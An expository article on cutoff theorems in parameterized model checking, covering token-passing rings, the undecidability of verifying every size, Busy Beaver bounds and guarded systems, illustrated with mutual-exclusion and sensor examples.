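# Cutoff and small-model theorems: when checking small systems settles every size

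## Stating the claim: a family of systems, a property and a cutoff

A cutoff theorem reduces a question about infinitely many systems to a question about a few small ones. Engineers design locks, schedulers and the protocols that keep processor caches consistent to work for any number of participants, but an automatic checker examines one number at a time. If a cutoff theorem covers the design and the checker finds no errors in systems of up to, say, four participants, then larger systems have none either. Without such a theorem, the result applies only to the sizes that were checked. The same problem arises for neural systems whose size can grow, including transformers, the networks behind current language models, which accept inputs of many different lengths.

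### Checking a system of one size

Model checking automatically explores all states of a finite system to see whether a property holds. The user describes the system as a set of states with transitions between them and writes the property as a formula. The checker starts from the initial states and follows every transition. If it finds a violation, it prints the run that led there. If it runs out of new states without finding one, the property holds. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for founding the field.

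In the mutual exclusion problem, several processes share a resource, such as a printer, and at most one may use it at a time. A process is in its critical section while it is using the resource. One solution arranges n ≥ 2 processes in a ring and gives one of them a token. Each process has three local states. In *waiting* it has no token, and it moves to *holding* when the token arrives. From *holding* it moves to *critical*, and from *critical* it passes the token to its neighbour and returns to *waiting*.

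With four processes there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations of local states, but the checker reaches only eight of them: the token is in one of four places, and its owner is either holding or critical. None of the eight has two critical processes, so the property holds for n = 4. This count is unusually small. If a waiting process can also switch from idle to requesting on its own, the number of reachable states becomes n·2ⁿ, which is 64 for four processes and about 21 million for twenty. Checking one size after another therefore soon takes a lot of computation, and it can never cover every size because there are infinitely many.

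Mutual exclusion is a safety property. It requires that the system never reaches a bad state, so a finite run is enough to refute it. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as every process entering its critical section, and only an infinite run can refute it (in a finite system, a run that ends in a loop). Designers usually need both, because a ring in which no process ever passes the token on satisfies mutual exclusion, but the processes without the token never enter their critical sections.

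### Asking about every size

The three-state program above is a process template, the finite-state program of which every process is a copy. The ring of four copies is an instance, and the family of all such rings, one for each n, is a parameterized system. In *Decidability of Parameterized Verification*, Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues distinguish classic model checking, which checks whether one finite system satisfies a specification, from parameterized model checking, which checks whether the system M(n) satisfies it for all n. They also require each process to be independent of n. A program with a loop that runs up to n, or a counter large enough to number all the participants, is a different program at each size and so has no single template.

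Emerson and Kahlon (2000), in *Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few*, note that the parameterized question is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly on every input. Positive results hold for particular classes of systems and properties, so both the system and the property need a precise language.

That language is usually an indexed temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time and quantifies over its processes. Aminof, Kotek and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized model checking of rendezvous systems*, write mutual exclusion like this:

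∀ i ≠ j. A G (¬critical_i ∨ ¬critical_j)

Read aloud: for any two different processes i and j, on all runs (A) and at every moment (G), either i is outside its critical section or j is. At a fixed size the quantifier is only shorthand. For four processes it expands into six statements, one for each pair, and an ordinary model checker can handle them. Khalimov (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, combines safety with liveness in one specification, with r for a request and g for a grant:

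∀ i ≠ j. G ¬(g_i ∧ g_j) ∧ ∀ i. G (r_i → F g_i)

Two processes never have a grant at once, and whenever a process makes a request, a grant to that process follows eventually (F).

The position of the process quantifier changes what a formula means. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, contrast ∀i. E F p_i with E F ∀i. p_i, where E means "on some run". If p is *critical* in the token ring, the first formula means that each process can reach its critical section on some run, which is true. The second means that on some run all processes are in their critical sections at the same moment, which the design forbids. Most cutoff theorems cover only formulas like the first, with all the process quantifiers at the front. Theorems often depend on the number of these quantifiers, and a formula with k of them is called "k-indexed". Most theorems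 also exclude the operator for "at the next step", because another process's private move advances time by one step, and a formula about process i should not normally depend on that.

### Two definitions of a cutoff

People who test distributed programs check small systems and hope that any bug in a large system also appears in a small one. In *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, a short companion to their book, Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues describe a cutoff as the formal version of this habit. Researchers define cutoffs in two ways that are easy to confuse.

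The token-passing and rendezvous papers define a cutoff as a number c such that, for every template and every formula in a chosen class, the formula holds in all instances if and only if it holds in all instances with at most c processes. The user therefore checks every size up to c.

Khalimov instead requires that, for every n ≥ c, the property holds at size c if and only if it holds at size n. Checking size c alone therefore settles every larger size. *Parameterized Model-Checking for Timed-Systems with Conjunctive Guards (Extended Version)* (2014) extends this to systems with several templates, where the cutoff is a list of numbers, one for each template. The proof has to work in both directions. One lemma shows that adding a copy leaves the truth of the formulas unchanged, because the extra copy can stay in its initial state, where by assumption it blocks no other copy. Another shows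 that removing a copy beyond the cutoff also leaves their truth unchanged.

A cutoff of Khalimov's kind is also a cutoff of the other kind, because if the property holds at every size up to c, it holds at c, and so at every larger size. The converse fails. Suppose the token carries one bit, initially 0, and every process flips the bit as it passes the token on. After a full trip round the ring, the bit has flipped n times. The property "the process that started with the token never receives it back with the bit at 1" therefore holds when n is even and fails when n is odd. Programmers tend to test sizes 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the property holds at all of them.

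The table gives the smallest cutoff under each definition for a single system and a single property, with sizes starting at 2.

| Sizes at which the property holds | Check every size up to c | Check size c alone |
|---|---|---|
| all | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3 and 4 only | 5 | 5 |
| all except 3 | 3 | 4 |
| even sizes only | 3 | none |

In the third row, size 4 passes and every larger size is correct, but the system of three processes is broken. Someone who relies on a "size c alone" theorem still has to check the sizes below c separately, or be sure that nobody will ever deploy them. Under Khalimov's definition, a failure at size c means that every larger system fails too, while under the other definition it means only that the family contains at least one incorrect system.

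### A cutoff that exists and a cutoff one can use

For one family of systems and one property, a cutoff in the "every size up to c" sense always exists. If the property fails at some size, c can be the smallest size at which it fails. If it never fails, c can be the smallest size in the family, which is 1, or 2 for the ring. Aminof and colleagues point this out near the end of the rendezvous paper and extend it to any finite set of formulas, where c can be the largest of the individual cutoffs.

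This doesn't help anyone check a system. Suppose somebody has checked a ring protocol at every size from 2 to 16 and found no fault. If the protocol is correct, the smallest cutoff is 2. Otherwise it is the size of the first failure, which might be 17 or 17,000. Finding the smallest cutoff therefore means answering the original question of whether the protocol is correct at every size. So it is uninformative to say only that a single system has a cutoff for a single property.

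A cutoff theorem is informative because it fixes the number c in advance. It either gives one c for a whole class of templates and formulas or gives a rule for calculating c from the template and the formula, for instance from the number of local states or quantifiers. If the class contains infinitely many formulas, a common c may not exist. The rendezvous paper, which studies processes that communicate by meeting in pairs, constructs a template in which a process can go back and forth between two states n times and then stop for good in a system of n + 1 processes, but not in any smaller one. Longer formulas can describe more of these trips, so no single c works for every formula.

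A common cutoff may also exist without anybody being able to compute it. Clarke and colleagues proved in 2004 that for each k there is a cutoff for k-indexed formulas about runs of token-passing systems, whatever the shape of the network. They added that their theorem "does not provide us with an effective means to find the reduction". For a given k and a given family of networks, the cutoff is a fixed number, and a program with that number typed into it decides the question. The theorem guarantees that such a program exists but doesn't identify the number. Aminof and colleagues show in the token-passing paper that a better proof could not remove this limitation in general, because for some families of networks no algorithm handles all k, although every k has its cutoff. They also show that the number can be calculated for rings and several other common shapes.

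A cutoff can also be too large to use in practice. For systems in which a process may make certain moves only while some other process is in a named state, a known cutoff is the number of local states plus two. A template with ten states then needs 12 copies, which together have up to 10¹² global states. A template with a hundred states needs 102 copies, which have up to 10²⁰⁴, far more than any search could visit one by one. Aminof and colleagues report that templates in real case studies usually have tens or hundreds of states, and that some of their own cutoffs for token-passing systems are exponential. As they note, such cutoffs are still useful for proving that an algorithm exists, but an engineer needs smaller ones. Smaller cutoffs are sometimes available, as with the request-and-grant specification above, for which Khalimov states that four processes are enough in a token ring.

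### What has to be on paper first

Theorems that give a usable cutoff depend on restrictions, most of which keep a process's behaviour from depending on the size of the system. A system is symmetric if swapping any two processes in a possible run gives another possible run, as happens when all processes run the same template and each is connected to all the others. Any process can then do whatever another can, so checking one process, or one pair, covers the rest. Under restricted communication, a process receives very little information about the others, for example only that a token has arrived. In a large enough ring, adding a process only delays the token, and a formula without the next-step operator cannot express that delay. Data independence applies where the number of possible data values grows instead of the number of processes. It requires that the program only store values, copy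 them and compare them for equality. Renaming the values then has no effect on what the program does, so a few distinct values can stand in for an unlimited supply.

To tell whether a theorem applies, the user has to describe the system in the theorem's terms. Aminof and colleagues list three items: how processes communicate, what language the specification is in, and which network shapes belong to the family. The user should also state the template, which is finite and does not depend on n, and any fairness assumption, such as ignoring runs in which the token never reaches some process. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (2017) notes that the definition of a cutoff can also vary with the notion of fairness. Bloem and colleagues wrote their survey partly because the published models use different terminology and slightly different assumptions, which makes comparing them tedious. Specialists make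 mistakes here too, and one published cutoff for rings turned out to hold only for formulas that do not mix "for all" with "there exists".

In the running example, the template has three states, the networks are one-directional rings of two or more processes, a single token carries no value, and the formula has two quantifiers, both "for all", at the front. Each of these details matters; for example, the ring with the flipping bit differs only in that its token carries one bit, and for rings with such tokens the parameterized question is undecidable, even for safety properties.

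## Finding out whether a computable cutoff can exist

For many kinds of system, no cutoff theorem can exist, so it is worth checking this before looking for one. The reason goes back to Apt and Kozen (1986), who proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every family of finite systems, whether all its members are correct.

### A family that fails only if a program halts

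The proof relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be unsolvable. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite program and an unlimited tape of memory cells. At each step it reads and writes one cell and moves one cell left or right. Some machines eventually halt and others run for ever, and no algorithm can determine for every machine which it will do.

Any Turing machine M can be turned into a family of systems. The system of size n runs M on an empty tape for n steps and enters a state called *error* if M halts within those steps. The property to check is that the system never enters *error*.

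Each system in the family is finite. In n steps M can move at most n cells from its starting point, so the system of size n needs only 2n + 1 cells of tape and a step counter that goes up to n. If M has five control states and two tape symbols, the system of size 10 has about 2.4 billion combinations of control state, head position, tape contents and step count, but its run passes through at most 11 of them, so a model checker finishes at once.

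At size n, the property holds exactly when M does not halt within n steps, so it holds at every size exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that decided whether the property holds at every size would also decide whether M halts, which is impossible.

This family is arguably artificial, because the step counter of the system of size n has to reach n, so the family has no single process template. A group of identical finite-state processes can supply the growing memory instead. Bloem and colleagues describe the usual proof, which simulates a two-counter machine. Such a machine has a finite program and two counters that hold non-negative whole numbers. It can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether a counter is zero, which is enough to compute anything a Turing machine can. A system of n + 1 processes can simulate it for n steps. One process, the controller, tracks the current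 line of the program, and the other n store the counters between them.

Aminof and colleagues work this out for a ring in which a process can choose the direction in which it sends or receives the token. All processes run the same template. The one that starts with the token becomes the controller, and the others become memory. Each memory process holds one bit for each counter, and a counter's value is the number of its bits that equal 1.

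To select a command, the controller sends the token clockwise round the ring, and on each trip every memory process moves to the next command in a fixed list. To execute the command, the controller sends the token counterclockwise. If the command is "add one to counter 1", the first process whose bit is 0 changes it to 1 and sends the token back the way it came. If all the bits are 1, the token goes all the way round and reaches the controller from the other side. The ring is then too small to continue, so the controller stops without reporting an error. In a test for zero, any process whose bit is 1 sends the token back, so the token goes all the way round only if the counter is zero.

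A ring of n processes can store counter values up to n − 1. If the machine halts, its counters reach some largest value, and every ring that can store this value runs the program to its end and reports the error. If the machine never halts, no ring reports the error. It is therefore undecidable for these rings too whether every size is free of the error, even though each process is finite and the same at every size.

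### How large the smallest failing size can be

In the Turing machine family, the smallest failing size is the number of steps M takes before it halts. Suppose a computable formula took the length of M's program and gave a number at least as large as the smallest failing size, whenever there is one. One could then run M for that many steps, and if it had not halted by then, it never would. That would solve the halting problem, so no computable formula can do this, however fast it grows.

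The essay *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* calls this the "Busy Beaver theorem", and considers the largest number of steps that a halting machine with a given number of control states can take. For machines with two tape symbols that start on an empty tape, this number is 6 for two states, 21 for three and 107 for four. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, proved in 2024 that it is 47,176,870 for five states. So there is a five-state program whose family is correct at every size up to 47,176,869 and wrong at every larger size. For six states, the largest number of steps is greater than a tower of fifteen tens, each the exponent of the one below.

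If a family passes at every size from 1 to 1,000,000, then M has not halted within a million steps. Some such machines halt later and others never do, and these results don't show which kind M is. Any confidence about larger sizes has to come from something else the user knows about the program.

The five-state number is a cutoff, because a five-state machine that has not halted after 47,176,870 steps never will. But to establish it, the collaboration had to prove that every five-state machine still running at that point runs for ever, so it had to determine which machines in the whole class halt before it had the cutoff.

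### Why a computable cutoff and a decision algorithm come together

A computable cutoff for a class of systems and properties is an algorithm that calculates a size c from the template and the formula, such that checking every size up to c is enough to determine whether the system is correct at all sizes. For any class where a program can construct and check the system at any given size, a computable cutoff exists exactly when correctness at all sizes is decidable.

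If the cutoff c is computable, we can decide the question for a particular system by calculating c and checking every size up to c. The answer is "yes" if all the checks pass and "no" otherwise. This procedure always finishes because there are finitely many checks and each one finishes. Aminof and colleagues make the same observation about classes in which a single c works for every template and formula.

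For the converse, suppose an algorithm decides the question. We can then compute a cutoff c for a system by running the algorithm on it. If it returns "yes", we take c to be the smallest size in the family. If it returns "no", we check the sizes in increasing order until one fails, and take c to be that size. This search must end because a "no" means that some size fails. The earlier proof that every single system has a cutoff used the same two values, but here an algorithm finds them.

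A cutoff obtained this way has no practical use, because computing it requires answering the question first. The argument is useful mainly for showing that if the question is undecidable for a class, no computable formula can give a cutoff for it, whether the formula uses the number of local states, the number of quantifiers or anything else. This is also why some of the token-passing cutoffs described earlier exist for each k but cannot be computed from k. The question is decidable for each fixed k but undecidable for all k together. Some classes of transformers have uncomputable length bounds for a similar reason. Conversely, any proof that the question is decidable implies that a computable cutoff exists, even if no paper states one, though it may be far too large to use, as with some broadcast systems.

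The assumption about single sizes is necessary. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* states that, given a cutoff, the question about all sizes is decidable if and only if the question about one size is. Aminof and colleagues note that their cutoffs for token-passing systems remain valid even if each process has infinitely many states. For such processes, a cutoff of four reduces the problem to rings of at most four processes, but checking a single ring may never finish.

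A system may have no cutoff of Khalimov's kind, where size c alone settles every larger size. The ring with the flipping bit is one example. A separate question is whether an algorithm can decide if a given system has such a cutoff. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) studies this question for processes that communicate by meeting in pairs, and reports no earlier technique for deciding it automatically. The property it considers is that some run ends with every process in a final state.

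### What a size-by-size search can find

Checking sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on is a good way to find bugs. If the system fails at some size, the search reaches the smallest failing size after finitely many checks, though in practice the user may run out of time or memory first. If the system is correct at every size, the search never ends, and the user never learns that it is safe to stop.

Programs that search for proofs of correctness succeed on many systems, but in an undecidable class, any such program that never accepts an incorrect system must miss some correct ones. If one found a proof for every correct system in the class, a user could run it alongside the size-by-size search. Either a proof or a failure would eventually turn up, so the question would be decidable.

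*Symmetric Proofs of Parameterized Programs* (2026) deals with device drivers, file systems and GPU code, where both the number of threads and the data can be unlimited. It cites Apt and Kozen to show that the problem is undecidable in general, then gives conditions under which its own algorithm is a decision procedure, meaning that it always finishes with the right answer.

Undecidability applies to a class of systems as a whole, so it may still be possible to prove that a particular system is correct. For example, a Turing machine with no halting instruction never halts, and one can see this without running it.

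### Assumptions that the theorems leave out

A cutoff theorem has to exclude any feature that would let the systems compute, but the paper may not mention the exclusion. In their survey, Bloem and colleagues found results that rest on such implicit assumptions.

For example, the 2004 theorem of Clarke and colleagues gives cutoffs for token passing in networks of any shape. Aminof and colleagues point out that it implicitly assumes that processes cannot sense or choose the token's direction. Without that assumption, a two-way ring can simulate a two-counter machine, as described above, and the question is undecidable even for formulas with one process quantifier. Someone who took the theorem to cover every token-passing network could apply it to a class for which no computable cutoff exists.

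Fairness assumptions are also sometimes left unstated. In their earlier work on rings, Emerson and Namjoshi implicitly ignore runs in which the token stops visiting some process, whereas Clarke and colleagues state this restriction explicitly. Aminof and colleagues say that dropping the restriction can change the size of their own cutoffs but not whether they exist.

Sometimes a condition is missing by mistake, as in the faulty ring cutoff mentioned earlier. In 2013, Khalimov, Jacobs and Bloem published a cutoff of 2k for formulas with k process quantifiers. Aminof and colleagues, who include two of those three authors, found a counterexample with three quantifiers, which states in effect that there are two processes such that every process is one of them or next to one of them. Each of the two accounts for itself and its two neighbours, so two opposite processes are enough in a ring of six,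 but any two leave out at least one process in a ring of seven. The formula therefore holds up to the supposed cutoff of six and fails at seven.

### Looking for the feature that computes

The simulations above need memory that grows with n, a way for one process to give commands to that memory, and a reliable test for zero. A user can check the real system for features that supply these three things.

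Arithmetic on process numbers is the most direct case. A variable that ranges from 0 to n can serve as a counter, so a single process with two such variables can simulate a two-counter machine until a counter exceeds n. The process only needs to add one, subtract one and compare with zero. A program that only compares process numbers for equality can do much less with them.

Messages that carry data can deliver the commands. Suzuki proved the undecidability mentioned earlier, for one-way rings whose token carries a value, in 1988. Aminof and colleagues allow one exception, in which a process that holds the token can always go on to send it with any of the possible values. The flipping bit does not meet this condition, because a process that receives 0 can only send 1. They observe that in all the extensions their theorems cover, a process cannot choose what information it sends or receives.

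Local memory needs a limit that does not depend on n, the number of processes. If each process has a buffer whose length grows with n, one process can run the Turing machine construction by itself. If the buffer has no limit, one process can simulate a complete Turing machine, and even checking one size is undecidable.

The test for zero is easier to overlook. Processes that meet in pairs can store a number as the count of processes in a certain state, but none of them can detect that the count is zero, because a meeting without a partner doesn't happen. Bloem and colleagues report that both safety and liveness are decidable for such systems when every process can meet every other. A guard that requires all other processes to be outside a state provides the test for zero, and systems that combine such guards with guards of the form "some other process is in this state" are undecidable.

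Unreliable communication can make an undecidable question decidable. In networks where processes broadcast to their neighbours, it is undecidable whether some process can ever reach a given state if the network may contain arbitrarily long paths, unless the network is fully connected. If any message may fail to reach some of its receivers, the question becomes decidable, because the processes can no longer simulate a two-counter machine.

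If the system has a feature that lets it compute, the user can stop looking for a cutoff theorem that covers every system with that feature. The user can either change the design, for example by capping a counter at a fixed value, and look for a theorem that covers the new design, or keep the feature and prove that this particular system uses it only in a restricted way.

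## Bounding systems whose processes pass a token

A process that can only pass on a blank token cannot send commands, so rings of such processes cannot run the simulations described above. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved in *Reasoning about Rings* (1995) that these rings have cutoffs between 2 and 5 for the most common kinds of property. The cutoffs do not depend on the template, so they stay the same however many states the process has.

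### The ring and its rules

The ring is one-way, as in the earlier example. *Decision Techniques for Parameterized Verification* (Lipparini, 2019) divides the template's states into those with the token and those without. Sending moves a process from a state with the token to one without, and receiving does the reverse. An internal move changes the local state but leaves the token where it is. At each step, either one process makes an internal move or one process sends the token and its neighbour receives it. The token carries no data and may start at any process.

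The theorem also assumes fair passing, meaning that every process receives the token infinitely often. Lipparini describes two ways to ensure this. The designer can build it into the template, for instance by limiting how long a process can hold the token, or the user can restrict the claim to runs in which the token keeps moving.

The following template for mutual exclusion has four states. A process without the token is *idle* or *requesting*, and an idle process may start requesting at any time. When the token arrives, an idle process moves to *holding* and a requesting process moves to *critical*. A process in either of these states can then send the token on and become idle again. Initially, one process is holding and the rest are idle. Every run passes the token fairly, because each process can make at most one internal move between two visits of the token, so the system soon can only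 pass the token.

### How a small ring imitates a large one

Suppose a property concerns processes 0 and 37 in a ring of 100. The other processes form two stretches between them, one of 36 and one of 62. The proof compares this ring with a ring of four, in which processes 0 and 2 correspond to processes 0 and 37 of the larger ring, and a single process replaces each stretch.

A state of the large ring matches a state of the small ring if the named processes are in the same local states as their counterparts and the token is in the corresponding place, either at a named process or somewhere in a stretch. The processes inside the stretches can be in any local state.

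The small ring can follow every move of the large one from any pair of matching states. If a named process makes an internal move or sends the token into a stretch, its counterpart does the same. If a process inside a stretch makes an internal move, or the token moves along inside a stretch, the small ring does nothing and the states still match. If the token leaves a stretch and arrives at a named process, the token in the small ring is with the single process that replaces the stretch, which may not be ready to send. Because passing is fair, that process can make internal moves until it is ready and then send the token to the counterpart, which can receive it because it is in the same local state as the named process.

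The large ring can follow the small one in the same way, except that one pass in the small ring may correspond to 36 in the large one. The named processes therefore go through the same changes in the same order in both rings, and only the time between changes differs. Between changes their states repeat, which logicians call stuttering. Lipparini reworks Emerson and Namjoshi's proof in terms of stuttering and shows that a formula about the named processes has the same truth value in both rings if it does not use the "next step" operator.

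A stretch must keep at least one process, because a formula can distinguish neighbours from processes that a stretch separates. If two named processes are neighbours, the token goes straight from one to the other. If a stretch separates them, there is a moment when neither has the token. Any two processes in a large ring are therefore in one of three positions: the second comes directly after the first, directly before it, or neither. A ring of four contains all three positions, but a ring of three lacks the last because any two of its processes are neighbours.

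Each of the other cutoffs is likewise the number of processes named in the property plus the largest number of stretches that can separate them. *Parameterized Synthesis* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2014) lists the first four rows of the table. Aminof and colleagues prove the last row for formulas whose process quantifiers are all "for all".

| What the property is about | Form | Named processes | Stretches | Cutoff |
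|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one process | ∀i. φ(i) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a process and its next neighbour | ∀i. φ(i, i+1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| any two processes | ∀i ≠ j. φ(i, j) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| a process, its next neighbour and any third | ∀i ≠ j. φ(i, i+1, j) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| any k processes | k quantifiers, all "for all" | k | k | 2k |

Users of the table have to count the processes in the formula, which may be more than the English sentence suggests. "At most three processes are requesting at the same time" means that no four different processes are all requesting, so k is 4 and the cutoff is 8. With the template above, this property holds in rings of two, three and four, because one process always has the token and so is not requesting. It fails in a ring of five. Someone who used the cutoff for two processes, which is 4, would wrongly conclude that the property holds in rings of every size.

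Lipparini's cutoffs require checking only size c, while those of Jacobs and Bloem require checking every size up to c. The difference matters for the property that, for any two processes, there are infinitely many moments when neither has the token. This property fails only in a ring of two, so checking size 4 alone would miss the failure.

### Checking the example at its cutoff

The mutual exclusion formula, ∀i ≠ j. A G (¬critical_i ∨ ¬critical_j), has no "next" operator and begins with two universal process quantifiers, so the cutoff is 4. A ring of four has 64 reachable states, by the earlier count of n·2ⁿ. Only the owner of the token can be critical in each state, so none of the six pairs of processes violates the formula. The rings of two and three have 8 and 24 reachable states, and they satisfy the formula for the same reason. Checking these 96 states therefore proves mutual exclusion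 for every ring of this template.

The second requirement is that every request leads to entry into the critical section: ∀i. A G (requesting_i → F critical_i). This formula has one process index, so the cutoff is 2. In a ring of two, process 0 is requesting in two of the eight states, one in which process 1 is holding and one in which it is critical. In both, the only possible move is for process 1 to send the token, after which process 0 is critical. The requirement holds at size 2 and therefore at every size, although a process in a ring of a thousand may wait for 999 passes.

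Lipparini applies the same cutoff to Milner's scheduler, a protocol in which each process needs the token to start a task and passes it on before working on the task. Two copies of the seven-state template are enough to check that no process starts a new task before finishing its last one.

Because the cutoffs do not depend on the template, a program can also search for a template that satisfies the specification in a small ring, and the theorem then extends the result to all rings. Jacobs (2019), in *Parameterized Verification and Synthesis*, reports that such a search took about ten seconds for the request-and-grant specification in a ring of four. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014), by Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov, applies the method to AMBA AHB, an industrial protocol for sharing a bus. But the search may never end. Jacobs and Bloem prove that no algorithm can tell, for every specification,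 whether a suitable template exists, even for a ring of two. A given template can be checked at the cutoff, but there is no general limit on how many states a suitable template might need.

### Why the "next step" operator is excluded

In the ring of two above, a requesting process is always critical one step later, so the formula ∀i. A G (requesting_i → X critical_i), where X means "at the next step", is true at size 2. It is false at size 3, where the token may have to visit another process first. A cutoff of 2 would therefore give the wrong answer for this formula, which names only one process.

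A larger cutoff would not help. In a ring of n processes, the longest wait from request to critical section is 3n − 5 steps, consisting of n − 1 passes and up to 2(n − 2) moves in which other processes start requesting. The formula "critical within seven steps", which can be written with enough X operators, holds in rings of two, three and four processes but fails in a ring of five, where the wait can take ten steps. For any cutoff c, the formula "critical within 3c − 5 steps" holds up to size c and fails at size c + 1. The proof breaks down where it ignores how long the token spends in a stretch.

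The sign of this problem in a written requirement is a deadline or a count of steps, such as "in the following cycle" or "within ten moves". The theorem covers "eventually" but gives no bound on the wait, so a user who needs a bound has to derive it separately as a function of n. Lipparini's theorems do allow a weaker form of "next" that skips all moves in which the named processes take no part and refers to the state after their next action. It can express "the next thing this process does is send the token", which does not depend on the size of the ring.

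### Networks other than rings

In a general network a process may have several neighbours, and the system picks one of them to receive the token. A theorem in *Verification by Network Decomposition* (Clarke, Talupur, Touili and Veith, 2004) extends the method to such networks. As Aminof and colleagues explain, the proof again keeps the named processes and discards the rest. The discarded processes no longer form simple stretches, so the proof records, for each pair of named processes, whether the token can go directly from one to the other and whether it can get there through unnamed processes.

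For k named processes there are finitely many such records, and each can be represented by a network of at most 2k processes. The user checks the template in these small networks and combines the results according to which records occur in the family being checked. The small networks need not belong to that family, so this does not yet give a cutoff. To get one, the user picks, for each combination of records that occurs in the family, a member that has it. The size of the largest member picked is a cutoff. For a strangely defined family, it can be impossible to determine which combinations occur, so some of these cutoffs cannot be computed.

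Cutoffs are easy to calculate for regular networks. Aminof and colleagues obtain a cutoff of 2k for two-way rings, as for one-way rings, and k + 1 for networks in which every process is connected to every other. In a fully connected network, all unnamed processes have the same connections, so one can represent them all. Stars, in which every process is connected only to a central one, also have a cutoff of k + 1. Checking mutual exclusion therefore takes four processes in a ring and three in a star. The k + 1 cutoffs remain valid when the formula mixes "for all" and "there exists", the combination that led to the mistaken cutoff for rings.

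These numbers apply only to runs in which every process keeps receiving the token, which is a stronger assumption outside one-way rings. In a one-way ring, a process can pass the token only to the next process, so the template can guarantee that every process keeps receiving it. In a fully connected network, two processes might pass the token back and forth forever while a third waits. The user has to make sure that the way the real system chooses the receiver prevents this.

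On general networks, cutoffs also depend on the logic. The 2004 theorem covers linear-time formulas, which describe single runs. Branching-time formulas can nest one choice of runs inside another, as in "on some run the system reaches a state from which, on every run, the token returns to process i". Each added level of nesting can describe one more branching of the token's route. Clarke and colleagues found a family of networks and a template for which, for each c, a formula with two process quantifiers and c levels of nesting is true exactly in the networks with at most c processes, so no single cutoff can cover all these formulas.

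Aminof and colleagues restored the cutoffs by fixing the nesting depth of the formulas. Every family of networks then has a cutoff for each depth d and each number k of process quantifiers. If the depth is unlimited, checking a formula for every size is undecidable for some families, even with only two process quantifiers. In rings, stars and fully connected networks, the depth makes no difference because deeper nesting adds no information about the token's possible routes.

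### Signs that a system falls outside the theorem

The most common problem is a token that carries data, a case that Ichiro Suzuki proved undecidable in *Proving Properties of a Ring of Finite-State Machines* (1988). In the ring with the flipping bit, the proof fails when a single process replaces a stretch of two. The two processes flip the bit twice and deliver it unchanged, but the single process flips it once, so the named process at the end of the stretch receives a different value and may behave differently.

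The user can notice this by checking what the message contains. A priority, a round number, a sender's name or a flag for "somebody is waiting" is data, and so is a choice between two types of token. Lipparini gives leader election as another application of token rings, using an algorithm where every process sends its own number round the ring and the others compare it with theirs. The cutoffs above do not cover this algorithm, because its messages carry numbers and its processes are not identical.

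Emerson and Kahlon proved in 2004 that rings with data still have cutoffs if the value can change only a bounded number of times, the template is deterministic, and the property names at most two processes. The cutoff grows with the template. *Decidability of Livelock Detection for Parameterized Self-Disabling Unidirectional Rings* (Farahat, 2026) claims a fast algorithm for another restricted class, in which each process stores a value from a fixed range and cannot act twice in a row by itself. The algorithm decides whether a ring of any size can run forever without making progress. Earlier work had proved this question undecidable under what appear to be the same restrictions, so relying on the algorithm would be unwise until someone explains the conflict.

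In networks where a process has several neighbours, letting processes choose the token's direction can break the proof. The proof takes the token's route in one network, finds a matching route in the other, and has the processes send the token along it, but a process that can refuse a direction may block that route. Two-way rings in which processes choose both where to send and from where to receive can simulate a two-counter machine, as described earlier. If processes control only the sending or only the receiving direction, verification is still undecidable for some families of networks. A process has this kind of control if its code contains a branch that selects a particular neighbour or declines the token from one. A process may record the direction from which the token came, as long as every direction always remains possible.

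The theorem also does not cover properties whose process quantifiers cannot all be moved to the front of the formula. In "whenever a process is critical, there is a later moment when all processes are idle", for example, "all" must stay inside "later". Aminof and colleagues cite a proof that such formulas can be undecidable even for processes that do not communicate. The user can test a requirement by writing it as a formula and trying to move every process quantifier to the front. This works for "at every moment, for all i" but not for "at some moment, for all i".

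The theorem also assumes that processes move one at a time, so it does not directly cover hardware in which a shared clock moves them all together. *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* states its cutoff of 2 only for rings without global inputs, which are outside signals that all processes can read. Real networks can also lose the token when a process crashes, and they then need a procedure to create a new one. The cutoffs do not cover this procedure, during which there may be no token or more than one.

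## Bounding systems with guards, pairwise meetings, broadcasts or vote counts

A process in a token ring receives no information about the others except that the token has arrived, which is why the cutoffs for rings do not depend on the template. In many other systems, a process can check the states of the others before it moves, meet one of them, send a message to all of them, or count their votes. Cutoffs exist for many systems of each kind, but most depend on the template, and they get larger as a single step can do more. With a twelve-state template, for example, 14 copies are always enough to determine whether any process can reach a bad state if processes can only check for another process in some state. If they meet in pairs, it can take 1,024 copies. With broadcasts, the number of copies needed can grow faster than any tower of exponentials as the template gets larger.

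### Guards on the states of other processes

A guard is a condition on the states of other processes that must hold before a process may move. A disjunctive guard requires at least one other process to be in a named set of states, as in "some other process is ready". A conjunctive guard requires all other processes to be in the named set, as in "no other process is in its critical section". In their 2000 paper, Emerson and Kahlon proved cutoffs for systems whose guards are all disjunctive or all conjunctive. These systems contain one process with template A, such as a server, and n processes with template B. The cutoffs count only the copies of B, and b is the number of states of B.

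For disjunctive guards, the cutoff is b + 2. It applies to formulas without the "next step" operator that describe process A and any one copy of B, whether on all runs or on some run.

Suppose each sensor in a group is in one of four states: *quiet*, *alerted*, *confirmed* or *alarm*. A quiet sensor may become alerted on its own. An alerted sensor may become confirmed if another sensor is alerted, and a confirmed sensor may raise the alarm if another is confirmed. The designer wants to know whether these rules allow a false alarm. Two sensors cannot raise one, because once one is confirmed and the other is alerted, neither can change state. With three, two sensors can become confirmed while the third stays alerted, and then one of the two can raise the alarm, so checking only sizes 1 and 2 would miss the problem. The theorem gives a cutoff of 4 + 2 = 6, and a system of six sensors has at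 most 4⁶ = 4,096 states.

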